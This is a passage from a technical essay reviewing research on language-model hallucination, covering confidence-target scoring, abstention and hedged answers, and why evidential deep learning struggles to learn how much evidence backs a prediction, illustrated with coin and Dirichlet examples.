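| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

Many earlier tests penalised errors without stating the penalty in the prompt. No single model can be best under those conditions, because the right amount of caution depends on the missing penalty. If the prompt states the threshold $t$, one model can be best at every setting. For each $t$, it answers when its chance of being right is above $t$ and abstains when it is below, which the researchers call behavioural calibration. An auditor can check this by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without having the model state its confidence. The researchers also want these instructions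 in the mainstream benchmarks that developers compete on, because they expect a few specialised hallucination tests to have little influence.

Kalai developed the idea in a lecture in March 2026, recorded by Horokh and Rizzo (2026) in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*. By then, Anthropic had used a test that deducted 1 point for each error. Kalai objected that this rule still rewards guessing whenever a model is more than 50% sure, and that a wrong figure for a lift's capacity is worse than a wrong expansion of an acronym. The lecture also described a simple filter that asks a model the same question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. With four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the filter reduced both fabrications and right answers on SimpleQA. It lowered net scores under ordinary instructions and raised them when the prompt included the scoring rule.

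The filter relies only on the spread of a model's answers. If the model spreads its probability over 365 dates, two draws will almost never match. If it puts 90% on one wrong date, both draws will give that date 81% of the time, and the system will then state it as fact.

### When the weight of evidence matters

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) recommends that reasoning about uncertainty start with the decision at hand. The confidence target supplies a clear one. Suppose a model has a second-order distribution over its chance $q$ of being right, with mean $m$. The average score for answering is then

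$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\right] = m - (1-m)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The score rises linearly with $q$, so only the mean of the distribution over $q$ matters, not its concentration. Beta(2, 2) and Beta(21, 21) both have mean 1/2, so the model should treat answers with these distributions the same way at every threshold. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, proves a more general result. If a predictor is calibrated, acting as if its predictions were the true probabilities is the best policy on average among all policies that see only the predictions. The available actions can include abstaining.

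This is a strong objection to the missing-evidence argument, but the last condition leaves room for evidence to help. Suppose a model is 70% confident in each of many answers and is right about 70% of them. Half of the answers are well supported, and 90% of those are right. The other half are thinly supported, and 50% of those are right. With a target of 0.75, the model always abstains and scores zero. If it could tell the two halves apart, it would answer the well-supported half and average 0.6 points per answer. But it could do this by raising its confidence to 90% for that half and lowering it to 50% for the other, which would leave no further use for a separate evidence score. In a one-off choice, then, evidence helps by improving the first-order probability.

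People who want a guarantee, and not just the best average result, do need to know the amount of evidence. Simeone gives a bound on how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true rate. For a coin and 95% certainty, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 2 + \ln 20}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of tosses. After 20 heads in 40 tosses, the bound is 0.23, so the true rate of heads is very likely at least 0.27. After one head in two tosses, the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing. A cautious person could reasonably bet on the first coin and refuse the second, although the best prediction for both is 0.5.

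Evidence also matters when one choice affects what the chooser will know later. Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, describe a gambler with many slot machines. All but one are known to pay out half the time. The last machine either always pays or never does, with equal chances. For a single play, every machine has the same 50% chance of paying. Over 100 plays, the gambler should try the last machine first, stay with it if it pays and switch to another if it doesn't. This wins 74.75 times on average, compared with 50 for playing any of the other machines every time. A gambler who knows only the 50% figures can't tell which machine is worth testing.

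To capture the difference, Wen and colleagues look at joint predictions, which cover several outcomes at once. One observer is sure that a coin lands heads two thirds of the time. Another thinks there is a two-thirds chance that it always lands heads and a one-third chance that it always lands tails. They agree about the next toss, but the first gives five tails in a row a probability of 0.004 and the second gives it 0.33. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) tested joint predictions on an image classifier. Adding a small extra network made them much better but hardly changed the quality of predictions for single images. So a system can get much better at representing what it doesn't know without making fewer mistakes on individual questions.

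For a language model, searching or asking the user is the closest thing to trying the odd machine. Even here, the first-order probability may be enough. Suppose a search deducts 0.1 points and always finds the right answer. With a 3-point penalty for errors, answering directly earns $4p - 3$ on average, so the model should search whenever $p$ is below 0.975. The model needs more than this probability only if its uncertainty is epistemic for some questions and aleatoric for others with the same probability. For example, it might give 60% to both a date and the outcome of the next toss of a biased coin, but an archive may settle only the date.

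Evidence weight also matters if the source might be wrong, because it affects how far the model should adjust its prediction, as it did for the observer of the two coins after each new toss.

Looking something up may not help even when the evidence weight is low. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) points out that an observation can reveal a lot about an unknown quantity and still be useless for the prediction someone needs. For example, a search could turn up a person's whole career without making their birthday any less uncertain.

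### Misleading probabilities

All of this assumes that the model's probability of being right is accurate, and defenders of evidence training can reply that it is least accurate where fabrication is most likely. Calibration is an average over many questions. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with 80% confidence. On familiar subjects it gives 900 answers, of which 85% are right, and on unfamiliar subjects it gives 100, of which only 35% are right. Overall, 80% are right, so the model is perfectly calibrated at this level. With a target of 0.75, it answers every question and loses an average of 1.6 points on each unfamiliar one. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) says more generally that calibration can support good decisions when outcomes are inherently random, but is less satisfactory when the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge.

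The reply gives a good reason to find out how familiar a question is to the model, but a weaker reason to have the model output a second-order distribution. If the model used familiarity to lower its confidence on the 100 unfamiliar questions to 35%, the confidence-target rule would work again. Experiments would have to show whether training can achieve this without an explicit signal for familiarity.

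The probability of a piece of text also differs from the probability that it is true. The sentence about Sweden's lakes was one example, and popular myths are another. If 80% of the relevant sentences in the training text repeat a myth, a model that matches the text will give the myth a probability of 80%. The OpenAI theorem assumes that all the training text is true, so it does not address this problem. Counting evidence would not solve it either, because a lot of text supports a popular myth.

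### Expressing doubt instead of abstaining

Yona and colleagues doubt that abstention can remove most errors without also withholding too many correct answers. They limit their argument to short factual questions that models answer without search or other tools. In their view, models have become more accurate on such questions mainly by encoding more facts, and much less by getting better at detecting which facts they lack. They call the resulting weakness a discrimination gap, meaning that even well-calibrated confidence does not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones.

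Published AUROCs for telling right answers from wrong ones mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. One method, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks. For biographies by GPT-4o-mini, the range was only 0.68 to 0.72. To estimate how many right answers a system would lose by withholding uncertain ones, Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, 75% of them right, with well-calibrated confidence scores and an AUROC of 0.71. To cut wrong answers from 25% of all questions to 5%, the system had to withhold 52% of its right answers. Per 100 questions, that leaves about 36 right answers, 5 wrong ones and 59 abstentions. With an AUROC of 0.85, the system would still lose about 28% of its right answers, and the loss would fall below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more.

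These losses come from invented score distributions, not from a measured model, and real losses could be quite different. Of OpenAI's two models on SimpleQA, the newer, more cautious one gave 65% fewer wrong answers than the other and only 8% fewer right ones. In the simulation, removing 65% of the errors would also remove about 35% of the right answers. The newer model may know more, so the comparison doesn't refute the simulation. But it suggests that a model that has been guessing at nearly everything can make a large first cut in its errors while losing few right answers, and that the heavy losses come with strict error targets.

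Yona and colleagues would rather have the model give its best answer and say how unsure it is. If a model is 60% confident in each of a group of answers and well calibrated, abstaining on all of them throws away the 60% that are right. If it hedges, the user gets those answers along with a warning. They call the goal faithful uncertainty, and measure it by comparing two numbers for each claim in a response. The model's internal confidence is the share of repeated answers that do not contradict the claim. The decisiveness of the wording is the probability that a reader would give the claim on the basis of the language alone. Faithfulness is then

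$$1 - \text{average of } |\text{decisiveness} - \text{confidence}|$$

Suppose a model states flatly that someone was born in 1961, but gives another year in 4 of 10 repeated answers. The decisiveness is about 1 and the confidence is 0.6, so the faithfulness is 0.6. Saying "Probably 1961, but I'm not certain" might bring the faithfulness close to 1. On a version of this measure that gives equal weight to each level of confidence, a score of 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to the model's confidence, and leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

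This goal is easier to reach than full factual accuracy because a model's wording only has to match its own repeated answers. For the same reason, a model that gives the same false date every time can state it flatly and still be perfectly faithful, which is the goal's main weakness. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes" and expect only more knowledge to fix them. Supporters of evidence training hope to catch these errors by detecting that the model has little evidence behind its consistent answer. The two proposals therefore compete less than they seem to, although Yona and colleagues doubt that models contain the information that evidence training would need.

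Hedging can also become an uninformative habit. A model could learn to sound unsure whenever a question mentions an obscure name, regardless of its own confidence. Fixed training examples make this worse, because an example that teaches a model to write "I don't know" is correct only if that model lacks the fact, and what it knows changes during training.

Yona and colleagues do agree with the advocates of evidence training that a single confidence score is not enough. A useful hedge has to give the reason for the doubt, such as "it depends on which war you mean" or "I don't recall the date". Repeated sampling can't supply that reason, because the answers vary both when the question is ambiguous and when the model doesn't recall the fact.

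## Whether a Dirichlet output can learn evidence from ordinary training

A Dirichlet output could in principle distinguish the two cases that repeated sampling mixes up. If a question is ambiguous, the mean would spread over several answers and the concentration $S$ would be high. If the model doesn't recall a date, the mean could look the same, but $S$ would be low. Getting a network to learn $S$ is hard. Evidential training tries to do this with ordinary data, where each example shows only the one outcome that occurred.

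### From network outputs to evidence

The standard version comes from Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, who designed it for image classifiers. Suppose there are $K$ possible outcomes, such as the ten digits or all the tokens in a vocabulary. Sensoy and colleagues replace the softmax with a function that sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones alone. They treat the result $e_k$ as the evidence for outcome $k$ and compute

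$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_k \alpha_k, \qquad m_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

As before, $\alpha_k$, $S$ and $m_k$ are the parameters, concentration and mean of a Dirichlet distribution. The vacuity, $u$, has the same form as the Credal Transformer's uncertainty score and equals 1 when there is no evidence. For example, a digit classifier that assigns 40 units of evidence to "3" and none to the other digits has $S = 50$. It gives "3" a probability of 41/50, or 0.82, and its vacuity is 0.2.

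The network also needs a loss to train on. If the right outcome is $y$, a single candidate distribution that gives it probability $\pi_y$ has the usual penalty of $-\ln \pi_y$. Evidential training averages this penalty over all the candidate distributions, weighted by the Dirichlet. The average has an exact formula:

$$\psi(S) - \psi(\alpha_y)$$

Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. When the parameters are whole numbers, the formula equals the sum $1/\alpha_y + 1/(\alpha_y + 1) + \cdots + 1/(S-1)$. With three outcomes, parameters (5, 3, 1) and the first outcome correct, the formula gives 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8, or about 0.63.

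A second term penalises evidence for the wrong outcomes. The training program resets the parameter of the right outcome to 1, so that (5, 3, 1) becomes (1, 3, 1), and measures how far this Dirichlet is from the uniform one, (1, 1, 1). It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and 0.63 here. The program multiplies the divergence by a weight $\lambda$, which rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data, and adds the result to the loss. On examples that the network can't classify correctly, the penalty pulls its output towards the uniform Dirichlet, which represents no evidence. Sensoy and colleagues raise the weight gradually because a full penalty at the start could push the output there before the network has learned anything.

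They used a squared-error version of the loss in their experiments because they had found that the digamma loss produced "excessively high belief masses", meaning too much evidence. They left the explanation to future work. Many later methods use the digamma loss, and the reason it produces too much evidence turns out to be a serious problem for them.

The extra 1 for every outcome is also a problem when there are many outcomes. The bound Wang proved on sharp predictions implies that a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can give one token a probability of 0.9 only if $S$ is about a million or more. Its vacuity is then at most about 0.1, even if there is little evidence for the prediction. Wang's two-output network does not have this limit.

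### Adding evidence to a finished language model

Training a large language model from scratch with a new loss takes a lot of compute, and fine-tuning a finished one with an evidential loss can reduce its accuracy. *Evidential Transformation Network* (Chun, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary and evidential fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on two multiple-choice tests. On RACE, the model's accuracy was 89.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 84.9% after evidential fine-tuning. On OBQA, the figures were 87.1% and 80.3%.

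Their own method leaves the model alone and adds a small network that rescales its logits. The small network reads the model's last internal vector and outputs a probability distribution over a positive scaling factor $A$. The program draws several values of $A$, and for each one it computes Dirichlet parameters from the logits $z_k$:

$$\alpha_k = \ln\!\left(1 + e^{A z_k}\right) + b_k$$

The constants $b_k$ are also learned in training. The program then averages the predictions from the draws, and about ten draws are enough. $A$ multiplies all the logits by the same positive number, so their order and the model's accuracy don't change. That number differs from question to question, so the same logits can give a high concentration for one question and a low one for another.

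Chun and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR). For spotting errors, this is roughly the share of accepted answers that are right, averaged as the system accepts more and more answers. A perfect ranking has an AUPR of 100, and a random one has an AUPR equal to the model's accuracy, which is about 90 on RACE. They also tested whether each score could separate the familiar questions from questions on mathematics, computer science and health from the MMLU benchmark.

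| Test | Top probability, ordinary model | Top probability, with the added network | Dirichlet score, with the added network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on RACE | 97.05 | 97.60 | 96.00 |
| Errors on OBQA | 96.94 | 97.15 | 94.57 |
| RACE against MMLU | 96.01 | 96.80 | 94.65 |
| OBQA against MMLU | 89.83 | 91.70 | 90.91 |

The Dirichlet score is $S$ in the first two rows and the better of two measures of the Dirichlet's spread in the other two. With the added network, the top probability, which is a first-order score, performed better in every row. The Dirichlet scores were worse than this new top probability in all four tests and worse than the ordinary model's top probability in three. So on these language tests the method improved first-order confidence, and using the concentration brought no further benefit. The OBQA comparison also slightly favours the new method because the model with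 the added network was more accurate (88.8% against 87.1%), which by itself raises AUPR.

In these tests, Chun and colleagues restricted the model's output to the letters A, B, C and D, so it could not invent text such as a name or a date.

The training target is another reason to doubt that $S$ measures evidence here. For every training example, the target is a Dirichlet with parameter $\nu$ for the right answer and 1 for each of the others. Chun and colleagues mention values of $\nu$ around 10,000. With four options and $\nu = 10{,}000$, the target concentration would be 10,003 for every question, whether its subject appeared in the pretraining data thousands of times or never.

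### One outcome does not reveal the concentration

Chun and colleagues themselves point out that ordinary training leaves $S$ undetermined. If a model fits its training data perfectly, the cross-entropy loss can approach zero while $S$ stays finite or while it grows without limit. The problem is more general than this. Under a Dirichlet distribution, the probability of observing outcome $y$ once is

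$$\int \pi_y \,\text{Dir}(\pi \mid \alpha)\, d\pi = \frac{\alpha_y}{S} = m_y$$

The concentration cancels out. In the case of the two coins, Beta(2, 2) and Beta(21, 21) both give heads a probability of 0.5, so neither a head nor a tail favours one over the other. Wang puts the same point in statistical terms: at a fixed mean, a single outcome carries zero Fisher information about $S$. (Fisher information measures how precisely data can pin down a parameter.)

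Having many examples doesn't help if the training program scores each one separately. If a context occurs a thousand times, the likelihood is a product of a thousand factors, each of which depends only on the mean.

In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) proved that if a loss first averages the candidate distributions and then penalises the average, any Dirichlet that minimises it has others with the same mean and a different concentration that minimise it equally well. They also trained a small network 40 times on the same 1,000 examples, changing only the random starting weights. The Beta parameters varied widely between runs, so a user who read them as evidence would have got a different amount each time from the same data.

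Pairs of outcomes do contain information about $S$. For example, the chance of two heads in a row is 0.30 under Beta(2, 2) and 0.26 under Beta(21, 21). Some newer methods score outcomes in pairs.

### Why the digamma loss favours certainty

The digamma loss does depend on $S$, so it seems to avoid the problem. Unfortunately, at a fixed mean it always prefers a larger $S$. Here is the loss for a mean of one half, where it is the same for heads and tails:

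| Concentration $S$ | Digamma loss |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.833 |
| 42 | 0.705 |
| 1,000 | 0.694 |
| Infinite | 0.693 |

This is because the penalty $-\ln \pi_y$ rises steeply for low probabilities. Suppose a learner splits its belief equally between a rate of heads of 0.3 and a rate of 0.7. If the coin lands heads, the penalties are 1.20 and 0.36, which average 0.78. If the learner instead puts all its belief on 0.5, the penalty is 0.69. Spreading belief over several rates therefore always gives a higher average penalty than placing all of it on their average.

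Wang proves the general case. The slope of the loss with respect to $S$ is

$$\frac{d}{dS}\big[\psi(S) - \psi(S m_y)\big] = \psi'(S) - m_y\,\psi'(S m_y) < 0$$

where $\psi'$ is the slope of $\psi$. To see why it is negative, multiply by $S$. This gives the value of $x\psi'(x)$ at $x = S$ minus its value at $x = S m_y$, and $x\psi'(x)$ always falls as $x$ grows. As $S$ becomes infinite, the loss approaches $-\ln m_y$, the ordinary cross-entropy.

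Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) had already described the consequence for a coin in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*. However many times the coin is tossed, the loss is lowest when the learner is completely certain that the true rate of heads equals the observed frequency. A learner that minimises the loss is therefore as certain that the coin is fair after one head in two tosses as after 20 heads in 40.

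This probably explains the excessive evidence that Sensoy and colleagues noticed. But their squared-error loss has the same tendency, because it equals the squared error of the mean plus the variance of the Dirichlet, $\sum_k m_k(1-m_k)/(S+1)$, which also shrinks as $S$ grows.

Experiments agree with the theory. In one of Wang's character-level models, with a 54-symbol alphabet, the median concentration was 22,061 without the KL penalty and 55 with it. A uniform Dirichlet over that alphabet has a concentration of 54, so the penalty brought the median down almost to the uniform value. Jürgens and colleagues trained with the digamma loss for up to 15,000 passes through the data, and the Beta parameters were still growing at the end.

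### What the penalty puts in its place

With the KL penalty, $S$ can settle at a finite value, but the penalty largely decides which value. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out the optimum. They consider the version of the penalty that covers all the evidence, including the evidence for the right outcome. If outcome $k$ follows an input with probability $p_k$, then the digamma loss plus $\lambda$ times the penalty is lowest at

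$$\alpha_k = 1 + \frac{p_k}{\lambda}, \qquad S = K + \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

The optimal concentration depends on the number of outcomes and on a setting the developer picked, but not on the amount of data. With $\lambda = 0.1$, both coins get Beta(6, 6), and so would a coin with a million tosses split equally between heads and tails. The penalty keeps the learner from becoming certain after two tosses, but it also leaves some uncertainty even after infinitely many.

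Bengs and colleagues cite a result that the answer given by Bayes' rule minimises the total loss over all observations plus a single KL penalty. For a coin with $n$ tosses, that gives the penalty a weight of $1/n$ per observation. Setting $\lambda$ to 1/2 for the barely tested coin and 1/40 for the other gives Beta(2, 2) and Beta(21, 21), which match Bayes' rule. A fixed $\lambda$ gives the right concentration only for inputs that occurred exactly $1/\lambda$ times. Adjusting $\lambda$ to each input would require knowing how often the input occurred, and developers who knew that could train the network on the count directly.

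Sensoy's version has a different flaw because it exempts the right outcome from the penalty. If the same token always follows a context, nothing limits the evidence for that token, and the loss keeps falling as $S$ grows. This happens whether a birthday occurred once in the training text or a thousand times.

Shen and colleagues also show that several well-known, differently motivated methods have objectives equivalent to this one. They include a version of Prior Networks, which also train on inputs chosen to be unfamiliar, and Posterior Networks, which estimate how densely the training data surround an input. The theorem describes the best possible output, given unlimited data and a network that can represent any function, and real networks can deviate from it. But Shen and colleagues also tested four of the methods on real datasets, and concluded that they can detect unfamiliar inputs even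 though they estimate uncertainty poorly. To improve these estimates, they propose training the network to imitate a group of models, each fitted to a different resampling of the data.

### Exposure drops out of the optimum

Wang proves a related result that covers many losses at once. Let $n(x)$ be the number of times that context $x$ occurred in training, which is its exposure, and let $\hat p(\cdot \mid x)$ be the proportions in which different tokens followed it. Suppose the loss for each position, $\ell$, doesn't itself depend on exposure. The total loss of a network $f$ is then

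$$R(f) = \sum_x n(x)\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \hat p(\cdot \mid x)}\, \ell(f(x), y)$$

If the network's output can vary independently for each context, training can minimise each term of the sum separately. The count $n(x)$ only multiplies its term by a positive number, which doesn't change where the minimum is. Two contexts with the same proportions therefore have the same best outputs, even if one occurred twice and the other 2,000 times. This holds for cross-entropy, the digamma loss and any KL penalty applied in the same way to each example.

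Real networks can't set each output independently, and Wang lists several ways in which exposure could still affect $S$. A context that occurred once always has proportions of 100% and 0%, so the proportions give some information about the count. Similar contexts share network weights. Rare contexts also receive fewer updates, so training may stop before their outputs reach the optimum.

To measure how closely $S$ tracks the true counts, Wang trained small networks on the novels *Moby-Dick* and *Emma* and computed the rank correlation between the two, after removing what the network's entropy and top probability could explain. With the digamma loss and the penalty, the correlation was 0.024 for *Moby-Dick* and 0.010 for *Emma*, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Dropping the penalty gave 0.015 on *Moby-Dick*, and Sensoy's original link between evidence and mean gave −0.006. Wang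 also tested random strings, where counts and probabilities could be set separately, and found that $S$ followed the probabilities and not the counts.

These are two-layer networks that read eight characters at a time. A large language model shares far more between contexts, and its training might leave a stronger trace of exposure in $S$. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but it does mean that nothing in the loss would make such a trace accurate.

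### The scoring-rule theorem

A natural response is to look for a better loss, and good losses exist for ordinary probabilities. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a forecaster who announces 0.7 has an average cross-entropy of 0.61, and one who announces 0.9 has 0.76. A loss is proper if no announcement has a lower average loss than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other announcement has a higher one.

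Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) extended these definitions to second-order distributions. Suppose a learner's true belief is the second-order distribution $Q$, but it reports $\hat Q$ and has a loss of $L(\hat Q, y)$ when outcome $y$ occurs. Its expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p \sim Q}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\, L(\hat Q, y) = \sum_y m_y(Q)\, L(\hat Q, y)$$

where $m_y(Q)$ is the mean probability that $Q$ gives to $y$. Their theorem for classification states that a loss cannot be proper if it meets either of two conditions:

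1. The loss is almost continuous in the reported distribution, and one report has a lower loss than another on outcome $y$ exactly when its mean probability for $y$ is higher.
2. For some outcome $y$, a report $\bar Q$ has a lower loss than a report $Q$ although $\bar Q$ gives $y$ a lower mean probability. In addition, the differences $L(\bar Q, y_k) - L(\bar Q, y)$, summed over the other outcomes $y_k$, are no larger than the same sum for $Q$.

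With only two outcomes, the second condition implies that $\bar Q$ has a lower loss than $Q$ whichever outcome occurs, so a learner that believed $Q$ would do better to report $\bar Q$. Bengs and colleagues connect the second condition with penalties that are too strong and push the learner towards flat distributions, and the first with penalties that are too weak. They acknowledge that the two conditions don't cover every possible loss, and they conclude that there "seems to be" no suitable loss.

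As printed, the first part of the theorem is slightly too strong. For a coin, the loss $(1 - m_y)^2$ meets the first condition, but no report has a lower average loss than the honest one. This loss still doesn't reward honesty about evidence, because Beta(2, 2) and Beta(21, 21) have the same loss.

The formula for the expected loss shows, without any extra conditions, that no loss comparing a second-order report with a single outcome can be strictly proper. The true belief $Q$ enters the formula only through its mean. Beta(2, 2) and Beta(21, 21) have the same mean, so two people with these beliefs have the same expected loss for every possible report, and any report that is best for one is also best for the other.

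Bengs and colleagues argue that the problem arises because the model predicts a distribution over distributions but is trained on plain outcomes, when it would need to be trained on a sample of distributions. They conclude that learning about one's own ignorance has to be Bayesian and start from a prior. Their argument does not apply to training on several outcomes from the same source, or to training that gives $S$ a separate target.

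### Comparing the spread with retrained networks

Even without a suitable loss, an evidential network might still produce a sensible spread. Jürgens and colleagues tested this on synthetic data. They generated inputs $x$ between 0 and 0.5, each with an outcome of 0 or 1, where the probability of a 1 was $0.5 + 0.4\sin 2\pi x$. They then trained an ordinary network separately on each of 100 freshly generated datasets and recorded how much its prediction at each point varied. They call the resulting distribution of predictions the reference distribution. Where the prediction varies a lot between datasets, a single dataset is not enough to determine it, so an evidential network trained on one dataset should report a wide spread.

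The evidential networks did not match the reference with 100, 500 or 1,000 training examples. With the digamma loss alone, the spread was close to zero everywhere. Adding a penalty of 0.01 widened the spread, but it was still wrong, especially for inputs above 0.5, where there were no training data. Penalties between 0.001 and 0.5 gave similar mismatches.

Jürgens and colleagues also prove that for any source of data there is some penalty weight, and some input, for which the evidential distribution differs from the reference. This result is weak because it leaves open whether a well-chosen weight could work. Their explanation is more useful: the penalty in effect fixes the total uncertainty across the training set, and the developer chooses that total in advance. The experiments provide better evidence than the theorem does that common settings fail to match the reference, though they use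 tiny networks and a single input variable.

Jürgens and colleagues say that the reference distribution should not necessarily count as the true epistemic uncertainty, since it depends on the choice of network and training method. If every retrained network makes the same mistake, the reference will be narrow and wrong. But an evidential network that doesn't even match the variation between retrained copies of itself can hardly be measuring how much its data support a prediction.

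### Replies from defenders

Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, accept that the penalty shapes the uncertainty and say that this is intended. They describe the penalty as a prior that keeps uncertainty high near the boundaries between classes and far from the training data, to prevent overconfident errors. This fits the conclusion that learning about ignorance requires a prior. However, an ordinary prior loses its influence as observations accumulate, while a penalty on every example does not, which is why the optimal $S$ stays at $K + 1/\lambda$. Their argument justifies caution in general, but not reading $S$ as an amount of evidence.

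Pandey and colleagues also found that evidential training can fail on the examples the network knows least about. If the network assigns no evidence to any outcome for a training example, the gradient for that example is zero and the network learns nothing from it. An evidential network of the original kind reached only about 36% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, which was nearly 40% lower than an ordinary network. They propose an extra term that increases the evidence for the right class. This helps the network learn, but it is another design choice that affects how much evidence the network outputs.

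Another reply is that some second-order models do pass a calibration test. Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, calls a model epistemically calibrated if, among all the cases where it outputs the same second-order distribution, the outcome occurs as often as the mean of that distribution predicts. Hoarau tested several methods on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes. MC-Dropout and DropConnect, which estimate uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a network, did fairly well. Bayesian logistic regression was almost perfect on simple artificial data but did poorly on the images, and random forests did worst of all.

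This is weak support for evidential training, because Hoarau tested no evidential model. The test is also easier to pass than its name suggests. Hoarau describes it as checking that the reported variance equals the average squared gap between the sampled predictions and the true frequency. That average squared gap is always the variance plus the squared error of the mean, so it equals the variance whenever the mean is right, however large or small the variance is. A forecaster who knew the exact rate of heads for every coin would pass even if they centered each prediction on that rate but gave it the wide spread suited to a coin tossed only twice.

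Hoarau also proves that if a model is calibrated in this sense, its spread adds no information about the outcome beyond what the mean provides. The model's concentration could still help in deciding whether to look for more information, but not in deciding which answers to withhold.

The best defence is that $S$ can be useful even if it is not a correct amount of evidence. To flag unfamiliar inputs, a system only needs $S$ to be lower for them than for familiar ones, and Jürgens and colleagues accept that this probably explains the good results of evidential methods on such tasks. The theorems about the optimum don't rule this out, because they concern inputs that occur in training. Training could also plausibly produce such a score. Sensoy and colleagues suggest that a digit classifier may learn to treat a large circle as evidence for a zero. An image with none of the patterns the network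 has learned would then produce little evidence for any digit.

Sensoy and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on letters. Its predictions for the letters were much closer to an even split than those of the rival methods, and its accuracy on digits was 99.3%, compared with 99.4% for an ordinary network. To compare the methods fairly, the researchers scored each one by the entropy of its mean probabilities. The result therefore shows that evidential training improved first-order predictions on unfamiliar inputs, but not that $S$ added information beyond those predictions.

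A larger, more recent comparison by Hofman and colleagues is less favourable. They tested many methods with the same network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Sensoy's method and Posterior Networks were consistently worse than a single ordinary network at choosing which predictions to withhold. They were also among the worst at detecting images from other collections, a task on which groups of separately trained networks did well.

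Even a good detector of unfamiliar inputs might miss many fabrications. A letter looks different from a digit, but a question about an obscure person's birthday has the same form as a question about a famous person's, and the obscure name may be made of common parts. The question is unfamiliar only because the training text rarely or never stated the answer, and the evidential loss does not train a network to detect this.

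## Training on repeated answers, on ensembles or on a stronger model

A single outcome contains no information about the concentration $S$, so a model has to learn $S$ from more informative training data. Researchers have tried using several true answers to the same question, the predictions of a group of models, and the predictions of a stronger model.

### Predicting answers in pairs

In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) train models on pairs of answers to the same question. The two answers are drawn independently from the process that the model should imitate, such as two people labelling the same photograph. The model predicts one answer from the question alone, then predicts the other from the question and the first answer. If the model already has the right distribution of answers, seeing one doesn't help it predict the other. Otherwise, its prediction should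 move towards the answer it saw. They compare this to a student peeking at someone else's answer, which only helps if the student doesn't know it.

The two coins show why pairs contain the missing information. Let $q$ be a coin's rate of heads, and suppose that, given the coin's record so far, $q$ has mean $m$ and variance $v$. The chance of heads on the next toss is $m$. The chance of heads on both of the next two tosses is

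$$\mathbb{E}[q^2] = m^2 + v, \qquad \text{where } v = \frac{m(1-m)}{S+1} \text{ for a Beta distribution}$$

| | Concentration 4 | Concentration 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads on one toss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Variance of the rate of heads | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| Chance of two heads | 0.30 | 0.256 |
| Chance of heads after seeing one head | 0.6 | 0.512 |

Someone who records many pairs of tosses can work backwards to estimate $v$ and $S$. If coins with a certain record land heads twice 30% of the time, then $v$ is 0.05 and $S$ is 4. The two tosses match 60% of the time at the lower concentration and 51% at the higher one, so it takes more than a hundred pairs to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence. The pairs also have to come from many coins with the same record, because tossing one coin repeatedly would reveal that coin's rate but not how much the rates vary among coins that look alike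 to the observer.

Johnson and colleagues call a model second-order calibrated if the true probabilities, across all the inputs it treats alike, have the mean and spread that it predicts. They prove that a model has this property exactly when its predictions for pairs of answers are calibrated in the ordinary sense, so developers can train it with the usual cross-entropy loss. This is stricter than Hoarau's test, which a model can pass with any spread as long as its mean is right. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) splits uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts using variances instead of entropies, so the total $m(1-m)$ is the average of $q(1-q)$ plus $v$. This gives 0.25 = 0.20 + 0.05 for the barely tested coin and 0.25 = 0.244 + 0.006 for the other.

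In the coin example, the spread depends on the number of tosses, but in a neural network it need not measure the amount of evidence. A network too small to learn some pattern will treat different inputs as if they were the same. If it is second-order calibrated, its spread should then be wide however many examples it trained on. This is an advantage when deciding whether to trust an answer, because a model can be wrong for reasons other than a lack of evidence.

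### Scoring an answer with and without a hint

To score an answer $y$, the program computes its probability once from the question alone, and again with $y$ itself in the place of the answer already seen. Johnson and colleagues call the ratio the cheat-corrected confidence:

$$C(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p(y \mid y)}$$

In the two sentences about lakes, the last word had a probability of 5%. Seeing one writer say that Sweden has beautiful "lakes" hardly changes the probability that another writer will choose the same word, so the ratio stays near 1. But if the model is given "Finland" as one true answer to the question of where Vänern is, it should raise the probability that the other answer is "Finland" from 5% to nearly 100%, which makes the ratio about 0.05.

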